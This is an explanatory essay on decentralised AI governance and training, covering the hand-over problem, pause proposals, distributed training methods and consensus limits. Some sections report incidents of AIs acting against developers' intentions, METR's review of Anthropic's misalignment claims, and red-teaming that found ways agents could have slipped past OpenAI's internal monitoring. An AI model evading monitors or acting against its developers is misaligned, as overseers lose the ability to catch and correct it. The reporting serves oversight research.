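Suppose a foundation's engineers think they have a 70 per cent chance of meeting each of the first five requirements for a shared AI. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of meeting all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Adding the requirement to stay level with rivals, also at 70 per cent, reduces the chance to about 12 per cent. An even chance of meeting all six would require about an 89 per cent chance on each.

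The outcomes are not independent. Money and skilled staff would help with all of them, and a quick way to check contributions would also speed up training. But the requirements conflict, so meeting one can make another harder to meet. The table gives invented figures for the five steps.

| How the steps are related | Chance at each step, if the earlier ones succeeded | Chance that all five succeed |
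|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% every time | 17% |
| Success makes later steps easier | 70%, then 90% four times | 46% |
| Success makes later steps harder | 70%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% | 3% |

If each of five steps has a 70 per cent chance of success overall, the chance that all five succeed could be anything from zero to 70 per cent, depending on how the steps are related. Multiplying the probabilities as if the steps were independent can therefore give a result that is far too high or far too low.

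The result also depends on how a critic divides up the project. A critic could split governance into ten parts, give each a 70 per cent chance, and make almost any plan look hopeless, including a company's plan to build safe AI. The 17 per cent figure illustrates how quickly the odds can fall and is not an estimate of the chances of Hyperon or any other real project.

### The hand-over problem

Somebody also has to build the system before everyone can share it. Dickens points out that the builders would then have to give it to everyone voluntarily, and they might decide not to.

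The builders would have the most reason to keep the system for themselves once they had succeeded. Sharing an AI that could bring wealth or military dominance would mean giving up far more than sharing a weak model, and a court might be unable to enforce a promise to share it against the people who controlled it. Even builders who weren't greedy might sincerely believe that the network's voting rules were not ready and that it would be safer to wait another year, then find the same reason to wait a year later.

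A real hand-over would also have to be permanent, since builders who could take the system back would still control it. But if the new governors turned out to be incompetent, nobody could undo the mistake. The builders would have to be sure the network could govern itself before it had ever governed anything so powerful.

Goertzel's approach avoids part of this problem by developing the AI on a shared network from the start, so that no company has a finished AGI to give away. This works only if the network reaches AGI before the companies do. The network's founders might also keep control of the rules, as Bittensor's foundation has with its three keys.

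### Small releases to everyone

Dickens's plan for gradual releases is meant to avoid the hand-over problem. Developers would start by giving everyone a personal AI assistant that was clever but not superintelligent. Each later version would be too small an improvement to defeat all the older ones combined, so a developer who withheld one would risk a conflict with the rest of the world and lose.

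A simple model shows how small the improvements might have to be. In this model, a side's power equals its share of the world's AI chips multiplied by the quality of its AI, and everyone else unites against a developer who refuses to share.

| Developer's share of the chips | How much better its private AI must be to outmatch everyone else |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 19 times |
| 20% | More than 4 times |
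| 50% | Any improvement at all |

The plan therefore depends on how widely chips are spread, as well as models. It also assumes that the rest of the world would find out about the new AI and manage to act together. A developer might secretly make several small improvements before anyone noticed that it had stopped sharing. This would be easier if the AI were doing most of the research.

Dickens gives the plan perhaps a 1 to 10 per cent chance of getting around the hand-over problem, and doubts that it would help if attack is easier than defence. Dickens offers no calculation for these odds, so they are best read as one critic's judgement that the plan is possible but unlikely to succeed.

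The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a different rule in June 2026, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for research on more advanced AI, but everyone else could use it for that. Howard argued that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, and that power would be spread more evenly. A more even spread of power is plausible, but the frontier would not necessarily stop advancing, because a rival could use the best model to build a better one. Howard does not want a slowdown and offered the rule as a challenge to companies that say they do.

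### The same treaty as a halt

Keeping the releases gradual would require the binding agreement, chip monitoring and shutdown powers that Dickens considers necessary for any balance of power between AIs. The agreement would also have to ban recursive self-improvement, in which an AI develops its own successor without human help. Every data centre might need a remote shutdown switch.

A halt to development would need much the same means of enforcement as gradual release, so governments that could enforce gradual release could also enforce a halt. Dickens therefore sees gradual release as riskier than a halt and no easier to achieve.

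A supporter might reply that more countries would sign an agreement that kept giving them better AI. Goertzel makes a related objection to treaties modelled on nuclear arms control. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI makes a country richer, so under a halt poorer countries would have to give up economic growth as well as military power. Gradual release could therefore be easier to negotiate than a halt.

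But gradual release would probably be harder to police than a halt. Any large training run would violate a halt, whereas gradual release would allow large runs and require inspectors to predict whether an unfinished model was going to be too big an improvement, which developers often can't predict themselves.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI said about self-improving AI

In June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark discussed recursive self-improvement and set out what a credible slowdown would require. They wrote that recursive self-improvement had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark had put the chance that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent.

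By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its main codebase. In one experiment, Claude-based agents studied whether a weak AI can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how far the agents closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

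Claude was less reliable at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had pursued an unhelpful approach and asked models to suggest a better step. Its best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

Favaro and Clark described three possible futures. Progress could stall, which they thought unlikely. AI could do most of the work of building AI while people still chose the direction, which they thought the evidence pointed to. Or AI could take over the whole process, in which case rare faults in today's models might grow more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people lost control.

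Favaro and Clark thought the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. A pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever secretly continued could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what would start and end a pause and who would settle disputes. Earlier arms-control systems took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark wrote that "we don't have that long".

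Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company would achieve much less, because another would become the front-runner. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself Asks Rivals to Slow Down* quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who thought Anthropic was promoting an option it never planned to take, with its stock-market flotation in mind. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, complained that the company warned of disaster and then raced ahead anyway. Neither criticism affects the conditions for a pause, which would apply to any laboratory.

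OpenAI's policy blueprint also called recursive self-improvement an urgent priority, according to Goertzel, but it did not ask for a slowdown. OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead, strengthen a government safety institution, and make defensive abilities grow faster than offensive ones. The institution would test leading models but could not approve or block their release. Goertzel objects that a preference for defence is as easy to train away as any other safe behaviour. This objection would be even stronger for a shared network whose participants could copy the weights.

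Opinion inside the companies had shifted by September 2026. Cotra (2026) recounts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both companies reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AIs acted against their developers' intentions. She lists *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, among writings by people who thought the risk of losing control was urgent enough to justify slowing AI development soon.

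### What sceptics would do instead

The halt that Dickens prefers would avoid the hand-over problem because there would be no powerful system to hand over. Existing models would still be in use, and countries would have to decide what evidence of safety was enough to resume development.

Other sceptics would allow a few developers to continue under close supervision. In one attempt at this, Anthropic has promised outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Amodei wants them to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

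A third possibility is an international project, in which several governments build the most advanced AI together and forbid anyone else to do so. This could end the race between its members and give inspectors fewer places to watch. But the leading country would have to give up its advantage to join, which is a larger version of the hand-over problem. The project would also be a tempting target for anyone who wanted to take control of it.

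### The same test for companies

A company that builds powerful AI has to meet the same requirements as a shared network. It has a clear advantage in keeping up with the frontier, which the leading companies define. It also knows who its staff are and can switch off its own servers. But thieves could copy its weights, and the company can correct only the faults it notices.

A company's managers can change its rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that Anthropic can raise safety standards across the industry far more effectively if it stays at the frontier. He may be right, but the change shows how the need to keep up with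 rivals can weaken a company's safeguards as well as a network's.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, published two reviews in October 2026 that bear on whether companies can detect and correct faults in their AI. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend (misalignment). Anthropic had raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

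Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case through eight claims, some of which back up others. It argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment existed. Layers like these can reduce risk quickly. To use invented figures, if there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is misaligned and an independent 10 per cent chance that the safeguards fail, the chance of both is 1 per cent. But a misaligned model might also be good at evading safeguards, in which case the failures would tend to occur together and the risk would be higher.

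Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their conclusion will therefore become less reassuring as models improve, unless the safeguards improve too.

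The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

The other review covered the system OpenAI uses to watch AI agents inside the company. An AI model reads what the agents do and flags suspicious behaviour for people to examine. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe three weeks of tests by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They could read OpenAI's internal code and interviewed about a dozen of its staff.

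*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers estimated the monitoring system was set up to cover 75 to 94 per cent of the activity of agents based on OpenAI's strongest models. When the tests began, it did not cover reinforcement learning, the training in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. The researchers also found several ways an agent could have avoided the monitor. For at least one gap, they could not check whether any agent had exploited it.

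OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but the researchers had not evaluated the fixes. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), the company said it now monitors all reinforcement learning runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

These findings weaken any argument that central control is enough to keep an AI correctable, but they don't show that a decentralised network would do better. Because OpenAI ran the whole system, it could let the researchers in, show them all of it and order repairs. In a decentralised network, thousands of owners would have to agree to install the same repairs, and some of them might be the people the monitoring was meant to catch.

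Outside evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can take away any authority it has, and that its ties would disqualify a financial auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The comparison with bank supervisors fails because a bank cannot dismiss a government supervisor. Still, METR has published criticisms that Anthropic and OpenAI can't have welcomed.

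Cotra notes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. Even with legal authority, a government inspector would face this problem, as would the members of a network.

METR had much better access for its next assessment of Anthropic. In November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

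METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic withheld from readers most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A network with public records would let outsiders check conclusions like METR's, but it would also let rivals read those records.

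## Can a leading model be trained without a data centre owner?

A shared network could restrain powerful companies and governments only if its AI were about as capable as theirs. Engineers have largely found ways around the slow internet connections between scattered computers, and in 2026 two groups reported substantial training runs that used strangers' machines. The bigger obstacle is computing power. By the end of 2025, the largest runs of this kind had used about a thousandth of the computing power that leading companies used to train their models, and the gap has probably grown since.

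### Why training needs fast connections

The simplest way to split training across machines is to give each one a full copy of the model and a different part of the training text. After each batch, each machine calculates how to adjust every weight to reduce the model's errors. Engineers call this list of adjustments a gradient. The machines average their gradients, all make the same adjustment, and move on to the next batch. Without averaging, the project would end up with many different models, each trained on a small part of the text.

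A gradient has one number for every weight, so it is about as large as the model, and the machines have to exchange it after every batch. Inside a data centre this is quick. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report on a system for training over the internet, describes links that carry hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in one server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, which is less than a hundredth of a gigabyte per second.

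Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what decentralised training would involve for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. DeepSeek-V3's developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), in batches of about 63 million. For each batch, a machine has to send its own gradient and receive the average across machines, and each number in a gradient takes up 32 bits.

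- Time per update: 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days
- Number of updates: 14.8 trillion ÷ 63 million ≈ 235,000
- Total: 235,000 × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

Unreliable machines cause further delay, because no machine can start the next batch until the slowest one has finished. Even Meta's run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 chips in its own facilities, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A company can replace a broken chip and restart from a saved copy, but a volunteer network may lose a machine every few minutes, and a run that restarted each time would hardly progress.

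### Exchanging updates less often

Google DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo in 2023 that lets machines work alone for much longer. Each round has four steps:

1. Every participant starts with the same weights.
2. Each trains its own copy on its own data for many batches.
3. Each subtracts its new weights from the old ones to find the total change.
4. The participants average these changes, apply the average to the shared weights, and begin the next round.

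The researchers found that participants could process up to 500 batches per round with only a small loss of quality. At 500 batches, participants exchange data one five-hundredth as often, which would shorten Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years to about 10.

Quality falls because the copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and the loss grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight has the same effect as dividing the computing power by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times the computing power of a central run. That figure is unreliable because it extrapolates from eight participants to 10,000, but it suggests that a very large network would waste much of its members' computing power.

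In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. It used DiLoCo with 100 batches per round and rounded each number from 32 bits to 8. At the peak, about 14 participants with eight H100 chips each trained for 38 minutes at a time and then spent more than 8 minutes exchanging changes, so they were waiting about 18 per cent of the time.

### Sending only the largest changes

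Covenant-72B used a newer method, SparseLoCo, which sends only the largest changes and rounds them very coarsely. Each participant records everything it left out and adds it to the next round's changes, a technique called error feedback.

In the rule below, w stands for the shared weights at the start of a round, wᵣ for participant r's weights after training alone, and eᵣ for r's record of unsent changes.

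- Change: dᵣ = w − wᵣ
- Message: mᵣ = Q(Top-k(β × eᵣ + dᵣ))
- New record: eᵣ′ = β × eᵣ + dᵣ − mᵣ
- New shared weights: w′ = w − α × (the average of all participants' messages)

Top-k keeps the k largest numbers in each block of weights and drops the rest, and Q rounds the numbers that remain. The setting β slightly shrinks old leftovers, and α controls how far the shared weights move. Lidin and colleagues set β to 0.95 and α to 1, then lowered α to 0.65 late in the run when progress began to stall.

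Suppose training changes one weight by 0.3 in every round, but only totals above 1 are large enough to send. Without error feedback, the shared copy of that weight would never change. Error feedback carries unsent changes forward, so the total grows from 0.3 to 0.585, then to about 0.86, and reaches 1.11 in the fourth round, when the participant sends it. Small but consistent changes therefore arrive late, while small changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out.

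Covenant-72B's participants divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent changes for only 64 weights in each block. Each change took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block. A block therefore required 64 × 14 = 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits needed to send every change in full. The participants also trained for 30 batches between exchanges, so each sent about 4,400 times less data than if it had sent every change in full after every batch.

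### Splitting the layers between machines

With both DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every participant needs enough memory for the whole model. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 72 billion weights needs 144 gigabytes, and training needs several times more for its working data. The best graphics card for a gaming computer has 32 gigabytes. People with ordinary hardware can therefore help train a large model only if each machine holds part of it.

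Pluralis Research, a company that develops ways to train models over the internet, divided its model Pluralis-8B into seven groups of layers, called stages. A machine holding the first stage processes some text and sends its output to a machine holding the second, and so on. The last stage compares the model's prediction with the real next token. An error signal then passes back through the same machines, and each calculates how to adjust its own weights. Several machines hold copies of each stage, so training can continue when one leaves.

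The difficulty is that data now has to cross the internet many times for every piece of text. Pluralis-8B represents each token as 5,120 numbers, so the output for a piece of 4,096 tokens is 671 megabits. Sending that between two stages would take more than three seconds at 200 megabits per second.

Pluralis reduced the data sent between machines about a hundredfold by restricting the layers' outputs to about 51 of the 5,120 possible directions. A machine therefore sends only 51 numbers per token, and the next machine reconstructs the full output exactly, just as one number is enough to locate a walker who stays on a known road. The restriction leaves the model with fewer weights to train than an ordinary model of the same shape, but Avraham and colleagues found no harm to training in tests with about a billion weights.

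Machines that hold the same stage also have to keep their copies of it similar. Every 20 updates, they average a different 5 per cent of their weights while training continues, so they average each weight once every 400 updates.

Splitting a model across machines becomes easier in one respect as the model grows. Doubling the number of values that represent each token doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the calculations within them, so the machines do more calculation for each bit they send. But a larger model may need more stages, and each extra stage adds a trip across the internet.

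### Covenant-72B and its old rival

Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, is the strongest evidence that a training run shared over the internet can produce a competent large model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tests. MMLU covers 57 school and professional subjects, and random guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | K2 (65B) | INTELLECT-1 |
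|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 |

Covenant-72B did about as well as two models of similar size trained in data centres. It also did far better than INTELLECT-1, though Covenant-72B is seven times larger.

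The comparison with LLaMA-2-70B is much less impressive given that model's age. Meta released it in July 2023, and by 2026 it was several generations behind the frontier. Matching it shows that the method works, but a network with a model three years out of date could not restrain a company with a current one.

The scores also don't show that training over the internet is as efficient as training in a data centre. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per weight per token, which gives about 4.8 × 10²³ calculations for Covenant-72B and 8.4 × 10²³ for LLaMA-2-70B. Covenant-72B reached similar scores with a little over half as many calculations, but Covenant AI had better training text to choose from than Meta had in 2023. A fair test would be to train the same model on the same data in both ways.

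Participants alternated between 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of exchanging data, so they spent 94.5 per cent of the time training. Lidin and colleagues say connections were limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but those speeds don't fit their other figures. Each message was about 16 gigabits, so a participant would need over two minutes to upload one and about ten minutes to download the messages of 19 others. The participants probably had much faster connections, which would be unsurprising given their hardware.

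Cruz estimates in *Orion-100B* that renting a participant's eight B200 chips costs about $50 an hour, and concludes that "almost no one can join". Cruz works on a competing system, but the criticism is fair. With a limit of 20 contributors per round, the run spread a small data centre's worth of equipment among many owners but didn't show that the public could supply it.

### Pluralis-8B and ordinary graphics cards

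Pluralis-8B is better evidence of what the public can train. Pluralis trained the model, which has 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026. Outside contributors could use only consumer and workstation graphics cards and one similar type of data-centre card. More than half of the 330 contributor machines had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, which are both gaming cards.

Contributors could leave at any time, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once around two-thirds of the way through, the model's errors rose briefly, then fell again without anyone stepping in. This is a considerable engineering achievement, since losing one machine can halt an ordinary training run.

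For each unit of theoretical computing power, the network processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a central cluster of H100 chips training a similar model. That is a modest loss if the graphics cards would otherwise sit idle, but the figure measures only speed. To check how well the model learned, Avraham and colleagues compared the run with a central one, whose model made slightly fewer errors. The central run covered only the first 27,000 of 60,000 updates. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison shows the effect of unreliable machines but not of compression.

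More people wanted to help than the network could use. Pluralis admitted about 60 contributors at a time. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, 404 of which never got in. Adding machines to a stage creates more copies that must be kept similar, and learning slows when the copies drift apart. A much larger network would therefore need better ways to combine people's work as well as more volunteers.

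Pluralis also did much of the work itself. It ran every machine in the first and last stages and four machines in each of the others. The first- and last-stage machines supplied 30 per cent of the pooled computing power. Pluralis's machines did all the averaging, and it used its own software to control who could join. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized", although they want later versions to work without a central organiser. Like Covenant-72B, Pluralis-8B had contributors with no common employer, but a company was still in charge.

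### A 100-billion-weight test and a contest

In 2026, Cruz and colleagues at Macrocosmos, a company that builds on the Bittensor network, went further with layer splitting. They divided a model with 100 billion weights into 16 stages and trained it on 48 A100s, an older type of data-centre chip, at five sites in the United States. The system ran at about 65 per cent of the speed of chips in one place.

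This run tested the system and did not produce a useful model. Cruz stopped it after two days because of the cost, when it had processed 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total. Reaching that total at the same pace would have taken about five and a half years. The run also used identical, reliable chips and was not open to strangers. But renting one chip for such a run can cost as little as $1.25 an hour, so layer splitting could let far more people take part than Covenant-72B did.

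After Covenant AI left Bittensor in April, a project called Teutonic took its place on the network. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* (2026) quotes Bittensor's co-founder Steeves, who goes by Const, as promising that spring, "We are going to train 1 Trillion." In August, Teutonic completed a model with 8.6 billion weights.

The model is good for its size. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports an MMLU score of 75.3, 8 points above Covenant-72B, which has over eight times as many weights. However, the project does not document whether the training text included test questions, which would inflate the score.

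Teutonic avoids the communication problem by holding a contest. Each competitor downloads the current best model, trains it privately and submits the result. If the new version predicts text reliably better than the old one, it becomes the starting point for everybody else. In 70 days the competitors made 2,163 challenges, and 203 succeeded.

The contest is a good way to find better training methods, because competitors can try whatever they like, but a poor way to pool computing power. Each competitor needs enough hardware to train the complete model alone, and the work behind nine out of ten challenges never entered the final model. Only people who already had a very large cluster could enter a contest to build a leading model.

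### A thousandfold gap in computing power

*Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of training on phones and other small devices, notes that only the largest technology firms can afford to pre-train large language models. The table shows how much smaller the decentralised runs were than those firms' runs. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest models had used about 1,000 times as much computing power as the largest decentralised runs, which puts the largest models at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ calculations.

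| Model | Calculations in training |
|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10²² |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Leading models, late 2025 | roughly 5 × 10²⁶ |

At the speed it reached in 2026, the Pluralis network would need about 1,800 years to do the calculations used to train a leading model of late 2025.

The 1,000-fold gap could close if recent growth continued. Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training had recently grown about 5-fold a year. On those trends, the gap shrinks by a factor of 4 each year and would close in log 1,000 ÷ log 4, or about 5.0 years, at the end of 2030. Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which would mean the middle of 2031. The growth rates matter more than this difference. If decentralised runs grew only 10-fold a year, catching up would take about ten years.

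Decentralised training runs appear to have grown more slowly in 2026. To stay on the earlier trend, a run would have had to use about 10²⁵ calculations by December 2026, about 20 times as many as Covenant-72B, which was already training when Epoch AI made its estimate. If the computation used for frontier models kept growing fivefold each year, it is now about 5,000 times what Covenant-72B used. Even if decentralised runs returned to their old growth rate, closing the gap would take about six years, until early 2033.

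### Where the chips could come from

Epoch AI doubts that decentralised runs will catch up this decade, mainly for reasons other than slow connections. It calculates that if INTELLECT-1's developers had compressed their messages further, they could have used 64 times as much computing power to train a model over the same connections. Exchanging data while training continued could allow a further increase of about 4 times. Developers have not tested all these methods together at a large scale, but there are enough of them that some will probably work.

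The problem is persuading enough owners to contribute their chips. The largest active decentralised network Epoch AI found had about 1/300 of the computing power of a leading data centre. The world had the equivalent of 15.7 million H100 chips in December 2025, and the largest data centres each held less than 2 per cent of that total, so a network could in principle assemble far more chips than any single site has. But most chips belong to companies that bought them for their own work or rent them out.

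Folding@home, a project in which people lent their computers to simulate proteins for medical research, gives some idea of how much computing power volunteers might provide. At its peak, it was more powerful than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. In 100 days of training an AI, its computers could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, roughly what GPT-4 required. That is about 40 times more than Covenant-72B required, but far less than the leading models of late 2025.

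Bitcoin shows how much more people will contribute when a network pays them. Its participants own about $30 billion of equipment. Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train AI, but the same money would buy a data centre able to train a model using 3 × 10²⁷ calculations, enough for a frontier model at the end of 2025. Based on the two examples, Epoch AI thinks decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger.

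Reaching the top of that range depends on finding somebody to pay the participants. Bitcoin rewards its participants with new coins that other people want to buy. A training network can also issue tokens, but it will be hard to support their price with income from a model that anyone can download and run for free. Pluralis hopes to solve this by preventing any contributor from obtaining a complete copy of the model, so that users have to pay the network.

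Better methods for distributed training also help the leading companies. Kryś and colleagues expect these companies to grow stronger by linking their own data centres. They have faster connections and more reliable machines than a volunteer network, and they do not need to attract volunteers.

Dispersed training does weaken rules that depend on governments being able to spot large data centres.

### Could cheaper training make up the difference?

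A network with little computing power could still build a good model if training became much more efficient. In September 2026, the AI company Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times fewer calculations. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that this took around half the calculations OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020 and cost about $500,000. Covenant-72B took roughly three times as many calculations. Magic's next model used ten times more computing power, cost about $4 million, and predicted text better than every publicly available open base model.

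This seriously challenges the idea that only the largest firms can afford to pre-train a good model. A network the size of Covenant AI's might be able to produce one people would choose to use in 2026, if Magic's methods also work with infrequent and heavily compressed exchanges.

But companies with large data centres can look for the same efficiencies and then train with a thousand times more computing power. Cheaper training would greatly help Naam's plural AI, in which many people need capable systems. It would help Goertzel's plan less, because a shared network meant to stay ahead of everyone else has to catch up with its strongest rival.

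### Improving a finished model

The work is easier to spread across separate machines after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, most of the chips' time goes to generating the model's attempts at practice tasks, and each machine can do this on its own with a slightly outdated copy of the model.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2. More than 800 machines helped improve a model with 32 billion weights, and the machines that produced attempts did four times as many calculations as those that adjusted the weights. But Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained. Such a network can change how a model behaves, but it depends on a company to keep publishing good weights.

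Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-3, a larger project of the same type, in a central facility, even though the company is known for decentralised training. Epoch AI thinks the project's success could lead to larger decentralised runs.

### Open research on donated chips

Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, makes its research public but trains on centralised hardware. In August 2026 it began training a model with 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active for each token. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run uses 11 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems, a total of 792 chips, and should take about 2.7 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is more than five times as many calculations as Covenant-72B's training took.

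The public can see much more of this project than of an ordinary open-weight model. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) says the team documents the entire run online, including the model's design, data and predicted performance. Outsiders can point out a mistake while there is still time to correct it. The team predicted the performance from models trained with 300 times less computing power, so anyone can check whether what it learned from small models holds for a large one.

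The foundation of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and his wife Lori donated the chips. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes this scale of computing as out of reach for most universities, non-profits and even companies. Open Athena, a non-profit, employs all of Marin's full-time engineers, of whom there are ten according to Hall. Pre-training was due to finish on 1 December 2026.

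Marin gets more computing power from one donor than Covenant AI got from at least 70 participants, and it avoids the losses from slow connections. It would still train its model with less than a hundredth of the computing power used for the leading models of late 2025. The public can study and copy everything the team learns, but another run of this size would need another donor.

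## Can strangers' contributions be checked?

A company that trains a model in its own data centre knows whose machines did the work. In an open network, some participants will have faulty chips or bad connections, and others will try to collect payment for work they copied or skipped. A few may want to ruin the model or plant a hidden behaviour in it. All of them send in long lists of numbers, and nobody knows in advance whose numbers are good.

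Two classic results in computer science limit what such a network can do. A group whose members have to agree can tolerate only a certain number of liars, and it is hard for a group of strangers to know how many members it has.

### Four machines and one liar

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some of them are traitors. Computers face the same problem when they have to agree on a shared record, such as a list of the updates that went into a model. The paper proves that a group with up to f traitors needs at least 3f + 1 members to be sure of agreeing, so four members can cope with one traitor and 100 can cope with 33.

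Three machines can't be sure of agreeing if even one of them lies. Suppose machine A announces whether to accept an update, and B and C tell each other what they heard. B hears "accept" from A, but C reports that A said "reject". Either C is lying or A told them different things, and B can't tell which. B has to follow A in case A is honest. But if A is the liar and told C "reject", C will follow A for the same reason, and the two honest machines will disagree.

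With a fourth machine, D, each machine other than A can take the majority of three values: the one it received from A and the ones the other two report receiving from A.

| | B's reports | C's reports | D's reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A honestly says "accept", D lies | accept, accept, reject | accept, accept, reject | D is the liar | B and C accept |
| A lies, telling B and D "accept" and C "reject" | accept, reject, accept | reject, accept, accept | accept, accept, reject | B, C and D accept |

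The machines then take turns in A's role, so every honest machine ends up with the same list of opinions and can count the votes the same way.

The proof assumes that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that machines notice when a message is missing. It also assumes that a liar can misreport what others said. If machines use signatures that nobody can forge, A's two contradictory statements become evidence against it, and Lamport and colleagues showed that agreement is then possible with any number of traitors. But on the internet, a message that seems to be missing may only be late. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer proved in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988) that when nobody knows how long a message may take, the 3f + 1 limit applies even with signatures. Many blockchains therefore rely on more than two-thirds of their validators being honest.

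Agreement doesn't make a decision good, so a network could agree to add a harmful update to its model. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty device may supply meaningless data, and that their method guarantees only that everyone uses the same data.

### One attacker with many names

The 3f + 1 limit is useful only if a network can count its members. In *The Sybil Attack*, John Douceur of Microsoft Research showed in 2002 that this is practically impossible in a large network of strangers unless some central authority vouches for their identities. Without one, two names can prove that they belong to different machines only by doing something one machine couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one machine needs for one. Douceur proved four weaknesses of such tests:

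- An attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest permitted member can pose as 50 members.
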